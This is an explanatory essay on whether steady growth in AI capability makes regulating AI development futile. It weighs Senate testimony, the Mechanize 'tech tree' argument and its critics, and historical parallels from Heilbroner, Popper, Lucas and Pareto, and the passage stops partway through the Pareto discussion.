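# Do trends in AI capability make regulating its development futile?

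## The claim that regulation cannot change the course of AI

Developers create artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT through training, which means feeding a program very large amounts of data and adjusting it until its outputs improve. Governments can regulate how people use the finished systems, for instance in medicine or hiring. They can also regulate development, meaning how companies train and build the systems, through licences, compulsory tests, pauses, or limits on the size of a training run.

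Some people hold that regulating AI development cannot change its course, because capability follows a regular trend that policy does not affect. This futility claim is about what regulation can do, so a person can accept it and still think a slowdown would be good.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him. By October, according to The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*, nothing had come of it, and the companies were still competing for as much investment as they could attract. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece arguing that a pause is feasible,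 describes the current opposing argument that regulation is unlikely to be effective and that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to sustain a pause.

### The argument in steps

People rarely state the futility claim in full. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. The capability of the best AI systems has grown at a regular pace for years.
2. It would go on growing at that pace under regulation.
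3. A rule that leaves the pace unchanged achieves nothing.
4. Therefore, regulating AI development is futile.

Past growth in AI capability is evidence that growth would continue under regulation, but anyone who claims that regulation cannot change the course of AI still has to explain why. The usual explanation is competition. If one company or country stops, another soon takes the same step. In an essay, the start-up Mechanize has defended a more ambitious explanation, that technologies arrive in an order nobody chooses.

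A critic can also argue, without disputing the forecast, that a rule can be useful even if it does not change the pace of growth. Who builds the systems, and with what precautions, may matter as much as when they appear.

### How people describe AI progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Testimony of Bill Dally* (Dally, 2023), a written statement to the US Senate by the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, instead reserved the term for a coming generation of models that would vastly exceed anything then available. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Others can then run and modify the model, and the copies will be hard to recall under a later law.

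Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetical steps such as one multiplication. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Altman told a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*) that the easiest way to decide which systems need a licence would be a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, but thought that would be harder to write. He also warned that a compute threshold might have to come down as researchers discover more efficient algorithms. A compute cap is stricter than either kind of threshold because it sets a legal maximum.

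His warning concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A developer who uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient has raised effective compute thirtyfold. If a cap had kept compute constant, effective compute would still have tripled. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that a limit on compute can hold capability down for long.

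A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to the compute, data and parameters used in training. A developer can use it to estimate how well a larger run will turn out, but not how much compute anyone will buy next year.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If time horizons double every six months, a two-hour horizon grows to sixteen hours in a year and a half. If a law slowed the doubling to once a year, the same growth would take three years. The curve would be just as regular, but the sixteen-hour model would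 arrive eighteen months later. So even if capability keeps growing regularly under a law, the law may have had an effect.

### Four things a rule might achieve

A rule on AI development might prevent a capability altogether, delay it, or change who builds it or how safely they build it. Regulation can be futile for one of these purposes but not for another.

The claim that regulation cannot change the course of AI is strongest when the goal is to prevent a capability from ever being built. A ban has to hold in every country that has the means to build the system, for as long as anyone there wants to build it, while gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute that a violator needs. Delaying a capability requires much less. A law that only postpones a capability by two years has failed as a ban, but the two years may have been worth having. Digital Journal reports that Amodei's stated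 purpose in calling for a slowdown was to understand the risks better.

Safety rules can succeed without delaying the arrival of a capability. In July 2023 Amodei asked senators for a system of tests and audits that would catch dangers before they did harm. He wanted restraints on biological risks in place by about 2025 or 2026 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, transcript, 2024). He wanted regulation quickly because he assumed that capabilities would grow fast.

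Opponents of regulation often warn that it will change who builds AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who himself favours an agency for AI, told the May 2023 hearing that heavy burdens might keep small companies out and leave only the big ones able to comply. Someone who objects to regulation because it would hand the field to large companies, or to another country, is saying that it would have an effect, though a harmful one. They cannot also call it futile without saying which aim it would fail to achieve.

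One bill can have several aims. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Sanders, a senator from Vermont, announced in a speech on 2 December 2026 that he would reintroduce his AI legislation in January. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes as AI that is better than the human brain at most of what the brain does, or that could endanger humankind. It would also require developers to suspend work on other advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and let the government break up companies that violated the law. Even if a permanent ban must fail, the suspension might buy time, and the requirements might make the eventual systems safer.

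### The claim in the US Senate

Politicians and company representatives make versions of the futility claim in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied about 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped short passages of testimony into broad themes. She reports that industry witnesses often put forward three ideas that senators took up: AI has tremendous potential benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies build it in the service of national values. In her analysis, the idea that AI is inevitable includes the argument that laws to limit its spread are neither possible nor desirable.

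Leach supports each theme with representative quotations but does not say how many statements fell under it, so the reader has to take her word for how common it was. Her figures for the witnesses are also inconsistent. Her methods section and appendix both give 21 people, but elsewhere she says that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives. The appendix assigns eight of the 21 (38%) to the technology industry alone and lists five more with mixed or former ties to it, which would raise the share to 62%. On the narrower count, she is wrong to describe the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry.

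The quotations are accurate enough, but they read differently in the full transcripts. Dally, for Nvidia, said in September 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and software crosses borders at the press of a button. He added that no nation controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. Nvidia sells the processors on which much of the world trains AI, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But Dally inferred from it that rules need every major power to take part to be effective, which is a claim about one country acting alone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) records that he accepted in the same hearing that AI services in high-risk sectors could need licences, though a licence for a medical service would regulate its use without changing how AI is developed.

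Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor in May 2023 and gone further, saying "there's no way to stop this moving forward." He said this while asking Marcus how Congress might set up an agency for AI, a few minutes after calling it obviously unacceptable for Congress to do nothing. Marcus answered that there were more genies to come, from more bottles. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quotes Booker as expecting no pause because no body existed to enforce one. Congress could in principle create such a body, so he was describing the law as it stood in 2023.

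Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, came closest to claiming that regulation is futile. In July 2023 he attributed the accelerating pace of AI to the quantity and speed of chips and the effectiveness of algorithms, and called it "an inexorable flow of development". He said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. Leach infers that he had given up on laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI development. She seems to be right about slowing it, but the transcript contradicts her about shaping it. In his opening statement that day, Blumenthal proposed licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, with tests and audits by outsiders. In September he told the next hearing that there would be regulation and that the only open questions were how soon and what kind. If he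 was right that the industry had no rules, he called its development inexorable before regulation had been tried.

Belief in inevitability extends beyond industry and its allies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that some scholars who are critical of AI also regard reform as futile, and argues that accounts of a predetermined path narrow the options policymakers consider. The belief may also be partly self-fulfilling. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

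### Unstoppable and easily harmed

Leach also notices that the industry's statements contradict each other. Its representatives call AI inevitable, but they also describe it as so fragile that anything beyond light and permissive regulation would make it stagnate. In May 2023, for example, Altman supported a licensing agency but said one danger was that it might slow American industry. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* reports that at a later hearing he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" and asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Taken at face value, that request implies that regulation can slow a developer down. Leach grants that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable and finds the assumption only implicit in his testimony, so the contradiction is clearer across the industry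 than in any single witness's statements.

Defenders of the futility claim have a good reply, which is that the two statements are compatible. They can say that AI development worldwide is unstoppable, while any one country's AI industry is easily harmed. On this view, strict rules in the United States would move development elsewhere without stopping it. Altman had this in mind in 2023 when he warned that China "or somebody else" might make faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told senators that a rogue actor might simply move the work to another country, and concluded that safety rules should be international.

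The reply removes the contradiction, but anyone who gives it concedes that regulation changes who builds AI and where. That is one of the four aims and, for governments that care about national power, perhaps the most important. They probably also concede some delay, because development that moves abroad continues at the old pace only if the people there are about as capable and well equipped as those who stopped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the July 2023 hearing that Chinese developers had mostly built copies of Western systems, and that the copies were not nearly as good. If he was right, an American halt at that date would have caused some delay at the frontier. The reply is stronger when this gap is smaller, and the gap changes from year to year.

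Relocation may also be harder than the reply assumes. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it typically does not just move to another country. AI may be an exception to this generalisation from other industries, since code and published models are easier to move than factories, though research teams and data centres are less mobile.

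The largest concession concerns rules that many countries share. If a national rule fails because developers can go elsewhere, a shared rule that left them nowhere else to go would not fail for that reason, as Dally and Bengio both said. The obstacle would then be getting rival governments to agree and to keep to their agreement. That obstacle is serious, but charts of AI capability cannot show how large it is.

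## The argument that technologies arrive in a fixed order

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now decides, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the sequence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. A treaty could in principle stop rivalry between governments from blocking a shared rule on AI development, but on this argument it would not change which technologies are developed or roughly in what order.

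### From the telephone to full automation

The essay starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. The essay calls the whole set of dependencies the tech tree and argues that people discover it rather than design it. The evidence it gives is that separate inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, and that isolated societies end up with similar technologies.

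The sociologist Robert Merton held that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of a patent application to come, for an almost identical design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937.

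Their one example from AI is OpenAI's GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like it first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues use Mexico as an example of isolated societies developing in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, the number zero, a nobility and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have a similar camera-like structure.

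The last step of the argument is about AI that replaces workers. The authors accept that governments can hold back a technology when good substitutes exist, as with nuclear power, but think that efforts to prevent one will fail if it gives quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think full automation would give such advantages because people would no longer limit how much work gets done. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI that replaces people will in the long run outcompete AI that assists them, and that the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

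The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. Its authors profit if talented people believe that full automation is coming anyway, though that doesn't make them wrong.

They also concede more than the title suggests. They write that barriers in the stream "will only delay the inevitable", and they accept that it may be possible to delay a decisive technology or regulate its use. They then urge readers to speed up automation. If one company can hasten automation, a law that stopped such companies could presumably delay it. By their account, a permanent ban on development would be futile, but they give no reason to think regulation couldn't gain time. They also say almost nothing about whether regulation could affect who builds the systems or with what precautions.

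### An earlier and more cautious version

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The claim that regulating AI development is futile requires only the first part of this view. Someone could believe that technology transforms societies and still think that societies choose which technologies to build.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended both parts, with many reservations. He argued that the steam mill followed the hand mill because technology advances along one main path, and a society that wants to follow it has to go through the stages in order. He too cited simultaneous invention, with Merton as his source. As evidence that technology makes few leaps, he noted that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He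 also thought that many scientists would be willing to predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, but this is weak evidence because their predictions could be wrong.

His better argument is that inventors need both knowledge and an industry that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity as an expensive toy. A useful one required large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Inventors could not have built the steam mill before a metalworking industry existed, however ingenious they were.

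Constraints like these set the earliest date at which a technology can appear, but not the latest. To show that regulation is futile, a determinist also has to show that somebody will build the technology soon after it becomes possible. The delay can be more than a thousand years, as it was with Hero's engine.

Heilbroner claimed a fixed sequence only for societies that are interested in originating and applying the technology, and he thought that rewards and social policy influence where they apply it. His example is the system of interchangeable parts, which the French introduced first and the English later reinvented. It failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, largely because the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular period, when technical change had been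 unleashed but the institutions for guiding it were rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967, which suggests he thought such control was possible.

His article renewed the debate among historians of technology, according to Smith (1994) in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints it. In the same collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguishes three meanings of technological determinism. Some writers mean that a society has let efficiency replace political and moral judgement. Others mean that technology escapes control because nobody foresees its consequences. A third group means that the laws of nature and the present state of technology leave only one possible future, which Bimber calls the nomological account. Barnett and colleagues rely on something close to the nomological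 account, though they soften it with the words "roughly" and "to a first approximation". Much of the public talk of inevitability fits the first meaning better, and a society that values efficiency above everything else can change its mind.

### Stopping one inventor and binding them all

Simultaneous invention can show that a technology did not depend on one inventor. If somebody had stopped Hall in 1886, Héroult would still have made aluminium. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, similarly argues that if Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both died early, another naturalist would have reached the theory of evolution by natural selection, though with different arguments and evidence. *Progression of the Inevitable*, a nearly identical text on Kelly's website, carelessly suggests that this person might have been Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who died in 1829, decades before Darwin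 and Wallace published. The book leaves his name out. Still, Kelly is probably right that the theory did not depend on Darwin and Wallace.

Regulation, however, usually applies to many inventors at once. A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, and a treaty can bind inventors in several countries. When two people invent the same thing in the same year, we can infer that stopping one of them would not have prevented the invention, but not what would have happened under a rule that bound both.

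How much regulation delays an invention can depend heavily on how many laboratories it covers. Suppose ten laboratories are working on the same invention, and each has a 10% chance of success in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a government closes one laboratory, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁹, about 61%. If a rule halves the chance for all ten, it falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. If nine obey a complete ban while the tenth ignores it, the chance falls to 10% a year, and the expected wait rises from about a year and a half to ten years.

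Real laboratories differ more than the ones in this example. The one that ignores the ban may be the best of the ten, or may hire everybody the others lay off, and its chance of success may rise every year as the work gets cheaper. Still, the example shows why having many inventors protects an invention against the loss of any one of them, but much less against a rule that reaches most of them.

The three historical cases also differ in who could have made such a rule. Bell and Gray were both subject to United States patent law, which gave the patent to Bell. The law did not stop the telephone from arriving, but it helped decide who owned the rights to it. Hall and Héroult lived under different governments, so a rule for both would have needed an agreement between France and the United States. Whittle and von Ohain worked in countries that would be at war within three years, and an agreement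 to leave the jet engine alone would have been hopeless. An agreement on any other weapon would have been just as hopeless, wherever it stood in the tech tree, because the obstacle was the relationship between Britain and Germany in 1937.

Merton's generalisation doesn't close the gap either, because it covers only discoveries that people made. It leaves out those nobody pursued, and it does not measure how long each discovery was possible before someone made it. Whether two inventions count as the same also depends on how broadly one describes them. Heilbroner admitted that "simultaneity" was an impressionistic concept, and in a footnote he quoted S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner read such clusters as a sign of order, but they also count against the idea that a problem usually has one efficient solution.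 Even if flight was bound to arrive, it could have taken any of several forms, some perhaps safer than others.

GPT-4 is a better example of speed because Barnett and colleagues at least estimate the delay, at about two years. They don't show how they got from Nvidia's revenue to the year 2020, and one model doesn't establish a pattern. But if developers do train a model about two years after enough compute exists for it, then they are waiting for compute, and a law that kept them from getting it would make them wait longer. Frontier AI would also have been easier for a government to find than the inventions in the essay. Nobody could have counted the people tinkering with telephones in 1875, whereas Barnett and colleagues could estimate the world's stock of AI compute from one company's sales.

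In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago argues that the rise of AI itself resulted from a series of choices that were not inevitable. Google published the design behind current language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a pledge of a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that the world is decades closer to general intelligence than it would otherwise have been. His evidence is that expert forecasts have become much shorter since 2020. This shows that the experts changed their minds, but not how AI would have developed without those choices. Another company might have done the same a few years later, but that would still have been a delay, and different people would have been in charge.

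### Carts, roads and zero

Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost straight, but had no carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads on their backs rather than to pull carts.

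The llama example is weak evidence, since an animal that can pull a cart may still be more useful carrying a pack on mountain paths. But Drago is right on his main point, that a society can know of a useful device and leave it mostly unused for centuries. He and Barnett and colleagues are partly talking about different things, use and discovery. Mesoamericans invented the wheel, as other societies did, but made little use of it. The difference matters a great deal for regulating AI, because a government that wants to delay a dangerous system cares mainly about whether anyone builds it at full scale, and less about whether anyone has had the idea.

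Drago does not mention that the same comparison contradicts the essay's claim about order. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they learned to calculate with zero, which they got from India through Arabic mathematics rather than discovering it themselves. The peoples of Mesoamerica had zero but no carts. If both societies were following one tech tree, they followed it in different orders.

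The similarities between isolated societies are also little evidence about timing. After ten thousand years of separate development, Spanish and Aztec societies still differed enough in ships, steel and guns in 1519 for one to conquer the other. If "roughly" covers a few centuries, as Barnett and colleagues could reply, then the evidence from isolated societies has no bearing on whether a law could delay a capability by five years.

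Drago also mentions an astronomical calculator that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. *Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post against determinism, adds the water mill, which was never fully developed in the ancient world, and the Betamax video cassette. Betamax is a poor example because people got home video anyway, on a rival's cassette. The water mill is a much better one, and its limited development may be due to slave labour, which Heilbroner says generally seems to inhibit the use of machinery. Ancient examples are still a limited guide to AI. Mesoamerica had no neighbour with carts that was getting richer at its expense, and Roman builders did not publish their recipe to millions of readers, whereas AI companies read each other's papers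 and hire each other's staff.

### Competition as the selecting force

Drago notices that the essay's claim narrows. The essay first claims that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but by the middle it claims only that those offering a quick and overwhelming advantage are certain to arrive. He thinks this makes the position unfalsifiable, because any technology people could have developed but didn't will count, after the fact, as one without a decisive advantage.

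This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle their evidence, but their narrower claim could be tested in principle. They could say in advance how large an advantage has to be and how long a ban can last before it counts against them. Human cloning shows why such a test is difficult. Nobody has openly cloned a person, and they answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They may be right, but allowing for a generation of restraint concedes a lot to anyone who only wants to slow AI down, unless the advantage from AI comes much faster. The argument therefore depends more on the speed and size of that advantage than on any order of invention.

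Drago also objects to their treatment of energy. They regard nuclear power as easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity can replace it. He replies that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while it was uncompetitive, and it became competitive. This shows that whether a substitute exists can depend on policy. It doesn't show that anyone can prohibit a decisive technology, and adding an alternative is politically easier than taking something away. Drago hopes to see a competitive alternative develop in AI too, with tools that assist people instead of replacing them. He has an interest in this too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI of that kind. He admits that it is speculative whether such tools could keep up with full automation.

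The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a more careful account of why decisive technologies spread. He published it in 2015 and restated it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, after becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt these technologies, in answer to an old saying among historians that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually come under pressure to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

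This gives a reason to expect that somebody will build what has become possible, which Heilbroner's constraints could not. It also explains why the wheel could remain confined to toys in Mexico. Dafoe thinks many historians of technology went wrong by studying inventions only in close detail. Close study shows dead ends and arguments about what a bicycle should look like, while a broader view shows long trends that no individual seems able to change. Both descriptions can be accurate, but laws on AI mostly work at the detailed level, where a few years' difference in timing and the specifics of a design matter.

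His examples of long trends include the economies of Germany and Japan, which were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their earlier path of growth within a decade. Someone who doubts that a pause in AI would matter could cite this, since developers might make up much of the lost progress once a pause ended. But the recoveries began after the bombing had stopped, so we can learn little from them about a restriction that stays in force.

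Dafoe's account also creates a problem for the futility claim. If the pressure comes from competition, its strength depends on how intense the competition is, and an agreement between the main competitors would weaken it, if they could reach one and keep to it. Dafoe does not conclude that people should give up. Asked about the complaint that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of agency, he replied that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of where the system will resist change, so that they can work on changes that will last. His team at Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises on regulation.

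### The appeal to thermodynamics

Some accelerationists look to physics for a stronger argument than competition. Effective accelerationism is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founding manifesto appeals to the physics of matter that receives a steady supply of energy. Under some conditions, such matter can arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy, which some physicists have suggested helps explain the origin of life. The accelerationists treat life, markets and AI as stages of the same process, and infer that anyone who resists AI is resisting thermodynamics.

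The inference fails even if the physics is right. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. This holds whether a country forbids large training runs or subsidises them, so the law gives no reason to expect one policy over the other. A general tendency towards greater energy use would not support the inference much either, because it implies no timetable. Life existed on Earth for more than three billion years before the first computer was built. To forecast the next ten years, accelerationists have to appeal to the behaviour of companies, investors and rival states, which is Dafoe's argument about competition.

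### Coordination and accident

Critics also object that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's inability to act together as permanent. The capacity of large groups to make joint decisions has changed over history and may grow again, perhaps with help from AI in forecasting or negotiation. A civilisation that coordinated well could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. On this view, the people building tools for coordination are in a race with the people making human labour worthless.

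This answers the strict claim that nobody can ever steer technology, but it is a much weaker ground for confidence about AI, because the change could take a century or more and AI developers expect to need far less time. The objection is stronger in a more modest form, which is that limiting frontier models requires the few governments that control the necessary chips and data centres to agree on something specific and check that the others comply, rather than a civilisation that acts as one. Governments have sometimes managed that with dangerous technologies. There are fewer nuclear weapons now than at their Cold War peak, even though they are the authors' main example of something humanity could not forgo.

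Another criticism starts from the fact that small causes can have large effects. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent to launching a nuclear torpedo from a submarine. Critics argue that if single decisions can matter this much, small differences accumulate over the years, and technological history must branch instead of converging.

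Petrov's decision may well have saved a great many lives, but it does not show that small causes generally have large effects. Some outcomes depend on one person, but others, such as the aluminium process that Hall and Héroult invented independently, have many people working towards them. Small differences add up only where nothing corrects them, and competition often does. If tiny causes did have huge and unpredictable effects on technology, a law would have unpredictable effects too, so the course of AI would not be fixed, but regulators would find it no easier to steer.

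The examples of Petrov and Arkhipov are more relevant to how people use a dangerous technology than to whether they build it. Both men acted years after the bomb had arrived, and in each case much depended on who happened to be there. Despite his interest in long trends, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that in pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of a few people. He gave this as a reason for leaving the research centre he had founded and going to advise the heads of DeepMind.

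## When a trend is mistaken for a law

Dafoe's long trends and those shown in charts of AI progress are patterns observed over a limited period. How far a lawmaker should rely on one depends on why it has held. The philosopher Karl Popper addressed this question in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the idea that history follows laws of development that nobody can change.

### Laws, trends and eclipses

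Popper distinguished laws of nature, which are universal and hold whenever their conditions do, from trends, which have happened in one place over one period and last only as long as the conditions behind them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces his examples. Predicting that a thread will break requires both the law that every thread of its kind breaks under more than one pound and the fact that somebody has hung two pounds from it. His example of a trend was Marx's observation that societies accumulate more and more means of production, which Popper thought we should hardly expect to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. He complained that people who believe in a trend unconditionally cannot imagine the circumstances in which it would stop.

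The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers predict eclipses by combining conditional laws with knowledge of where the sun, earth and moon are, though the predictions seem unconditional. This works over long periods only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither.

Someone who extends a chart of AI capability to 2030 is also making an unconditional prediction. To derive it in Popper's way, they would need a conditional statement about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute and research, and separate evidence that developers will keep supplying both. A legal limit on compute could make the prediction false even if the conditional statement is true.

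Popper's distinction doesn't refute the futility claim, because governments may be unable to change the conditions behind a trend in time. The number of 70-year-olds in 2035 also depends on conditions, but no law can now increase the number of people born in 1965. *Historical Laws* (1959), a review of *The Poverty of Historicism*, often questions whether anyone actually held the views Popper criticizes. Similarly, few people would deny that a nuclear war could interrupt AI progress. A sensible defender of the futility claim says only that no likely regulation would interrupt it, so the dispute is about how the conditions behind that progress respond to policy.

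Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because it would then already have that knowledge. AI progress depends on discoveries, but its overall pace may still be predictable even if individual discoveries are not, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires next year without knowing whose house will burn. Popper's argument is also a problem for regulators, because anyone who promises that a compute cap will hold capability at a certain level is predicting that researchers won't find much better methods. Popper concluded that governments should avoid grand plans and prefer limited measures whose effects they can check and correct.

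### Why a good forecast can be a bad guide to policy

Economists met the same problem in the 1970s. They used large statistical models of the economy both to forecast the next year and to work out what a new policy would do. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models' success at forecasting was no evidence that they were useful for judging policies.

His main target was the Phillips curve, the pattern in past data of higher inflation when unemployment was lower. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces his motivation to Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who had argued that the drop in unemployment would not last. Once people expected the higher inflation, they would allow for it in their wages and prices, and unemployment would return to its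 earlier level.

Lucas wrote the general problem as an equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, e for random shocks, and θ for a set of numbers estimated from past data. To test a policy, the analyst changes x and leaves F and θ alone. But F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. Households, for instance, spend more of a pay rise they think will last than of a windfall. If most income changes in a period were lasting, a model fitted to that period will describe it correctly but overestimate how much households would spend from a one-off tax rebate.

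Lucas noticed that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and kept refitting their equations and adjusting them for recent errors. He took this as a sign that the relationships were drifting. Frequent adjustment can keep a forecast accurate for the next few months even if the model is useless for comparing long-term policies. Likewise, someone who has forecast AI progress well for five years under light regulation has not shown that they can forecast it under stricter regulation.

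The critique doesn't favour regulation, though. Under a compute cap, progress might slow less than past data suggest because developers moved staff from building larger models to finding more efficient methods, or it might slow more because investors lost interest once the largest training runs were illegal. Lucas's argument doesn't show which is more likely, or that the change would be large. Keynesian economists who tested whether changes in policy and behaviour could explain the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s generally found other causes.

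Lucas made an exception that a defender of the futility claim might cite. In a footnote, he wrote that some of the drift came from technological change and was probably well described as a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps. He was treating technology as an outside influence on the economy. That assumption is convenient in a study of inflation, but the dispute about AI is over whether policy can affect technology.

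### Pareto's income curve

In his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Albert Hirschman studied the reactions against successive advances in citizenship, beginning with equality before the law. He expanded the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which describes the "futility thesis", the argument that a reform will have no noticeable effect because the underlying structure cannot change. One of his examples is the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

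In the 1890s, Pareto found that tax statistics from different places fitted nearly the same curve. The curve is N = A/xᵅ, leaving out a constant that he found to be close to zero, where N is the number of people with an income above x, and α lies between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, about 35% as many people have an income above 2x as above x. In Hirschman's account, Pareto and his followers treated this finding as a natural law and concluded that trying to change the distribution of income through expropriation, taxes or welfare was futile, and that only growth in total wealth could help the poor.

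Pareto was more careful than this in *The New Theories of Economics*, where he replied to critics in 1897. He wrote that the law was empirical and "may not always remain true", and that a well-attested exception would not greatly surprise him. He compared the law to Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton had explained them. He also wrote that a socialist government seeking the greatest well-being should redistribute directly, for example by taxing some people for the benefit of others, which suggests he thought taxes could redistribute some income. But in his *Cours d'économie politique*, published shortly before, he had argued that inequality could fall only if total income grew faster than the population, which is much closer to the view Hirschman attributes to him.

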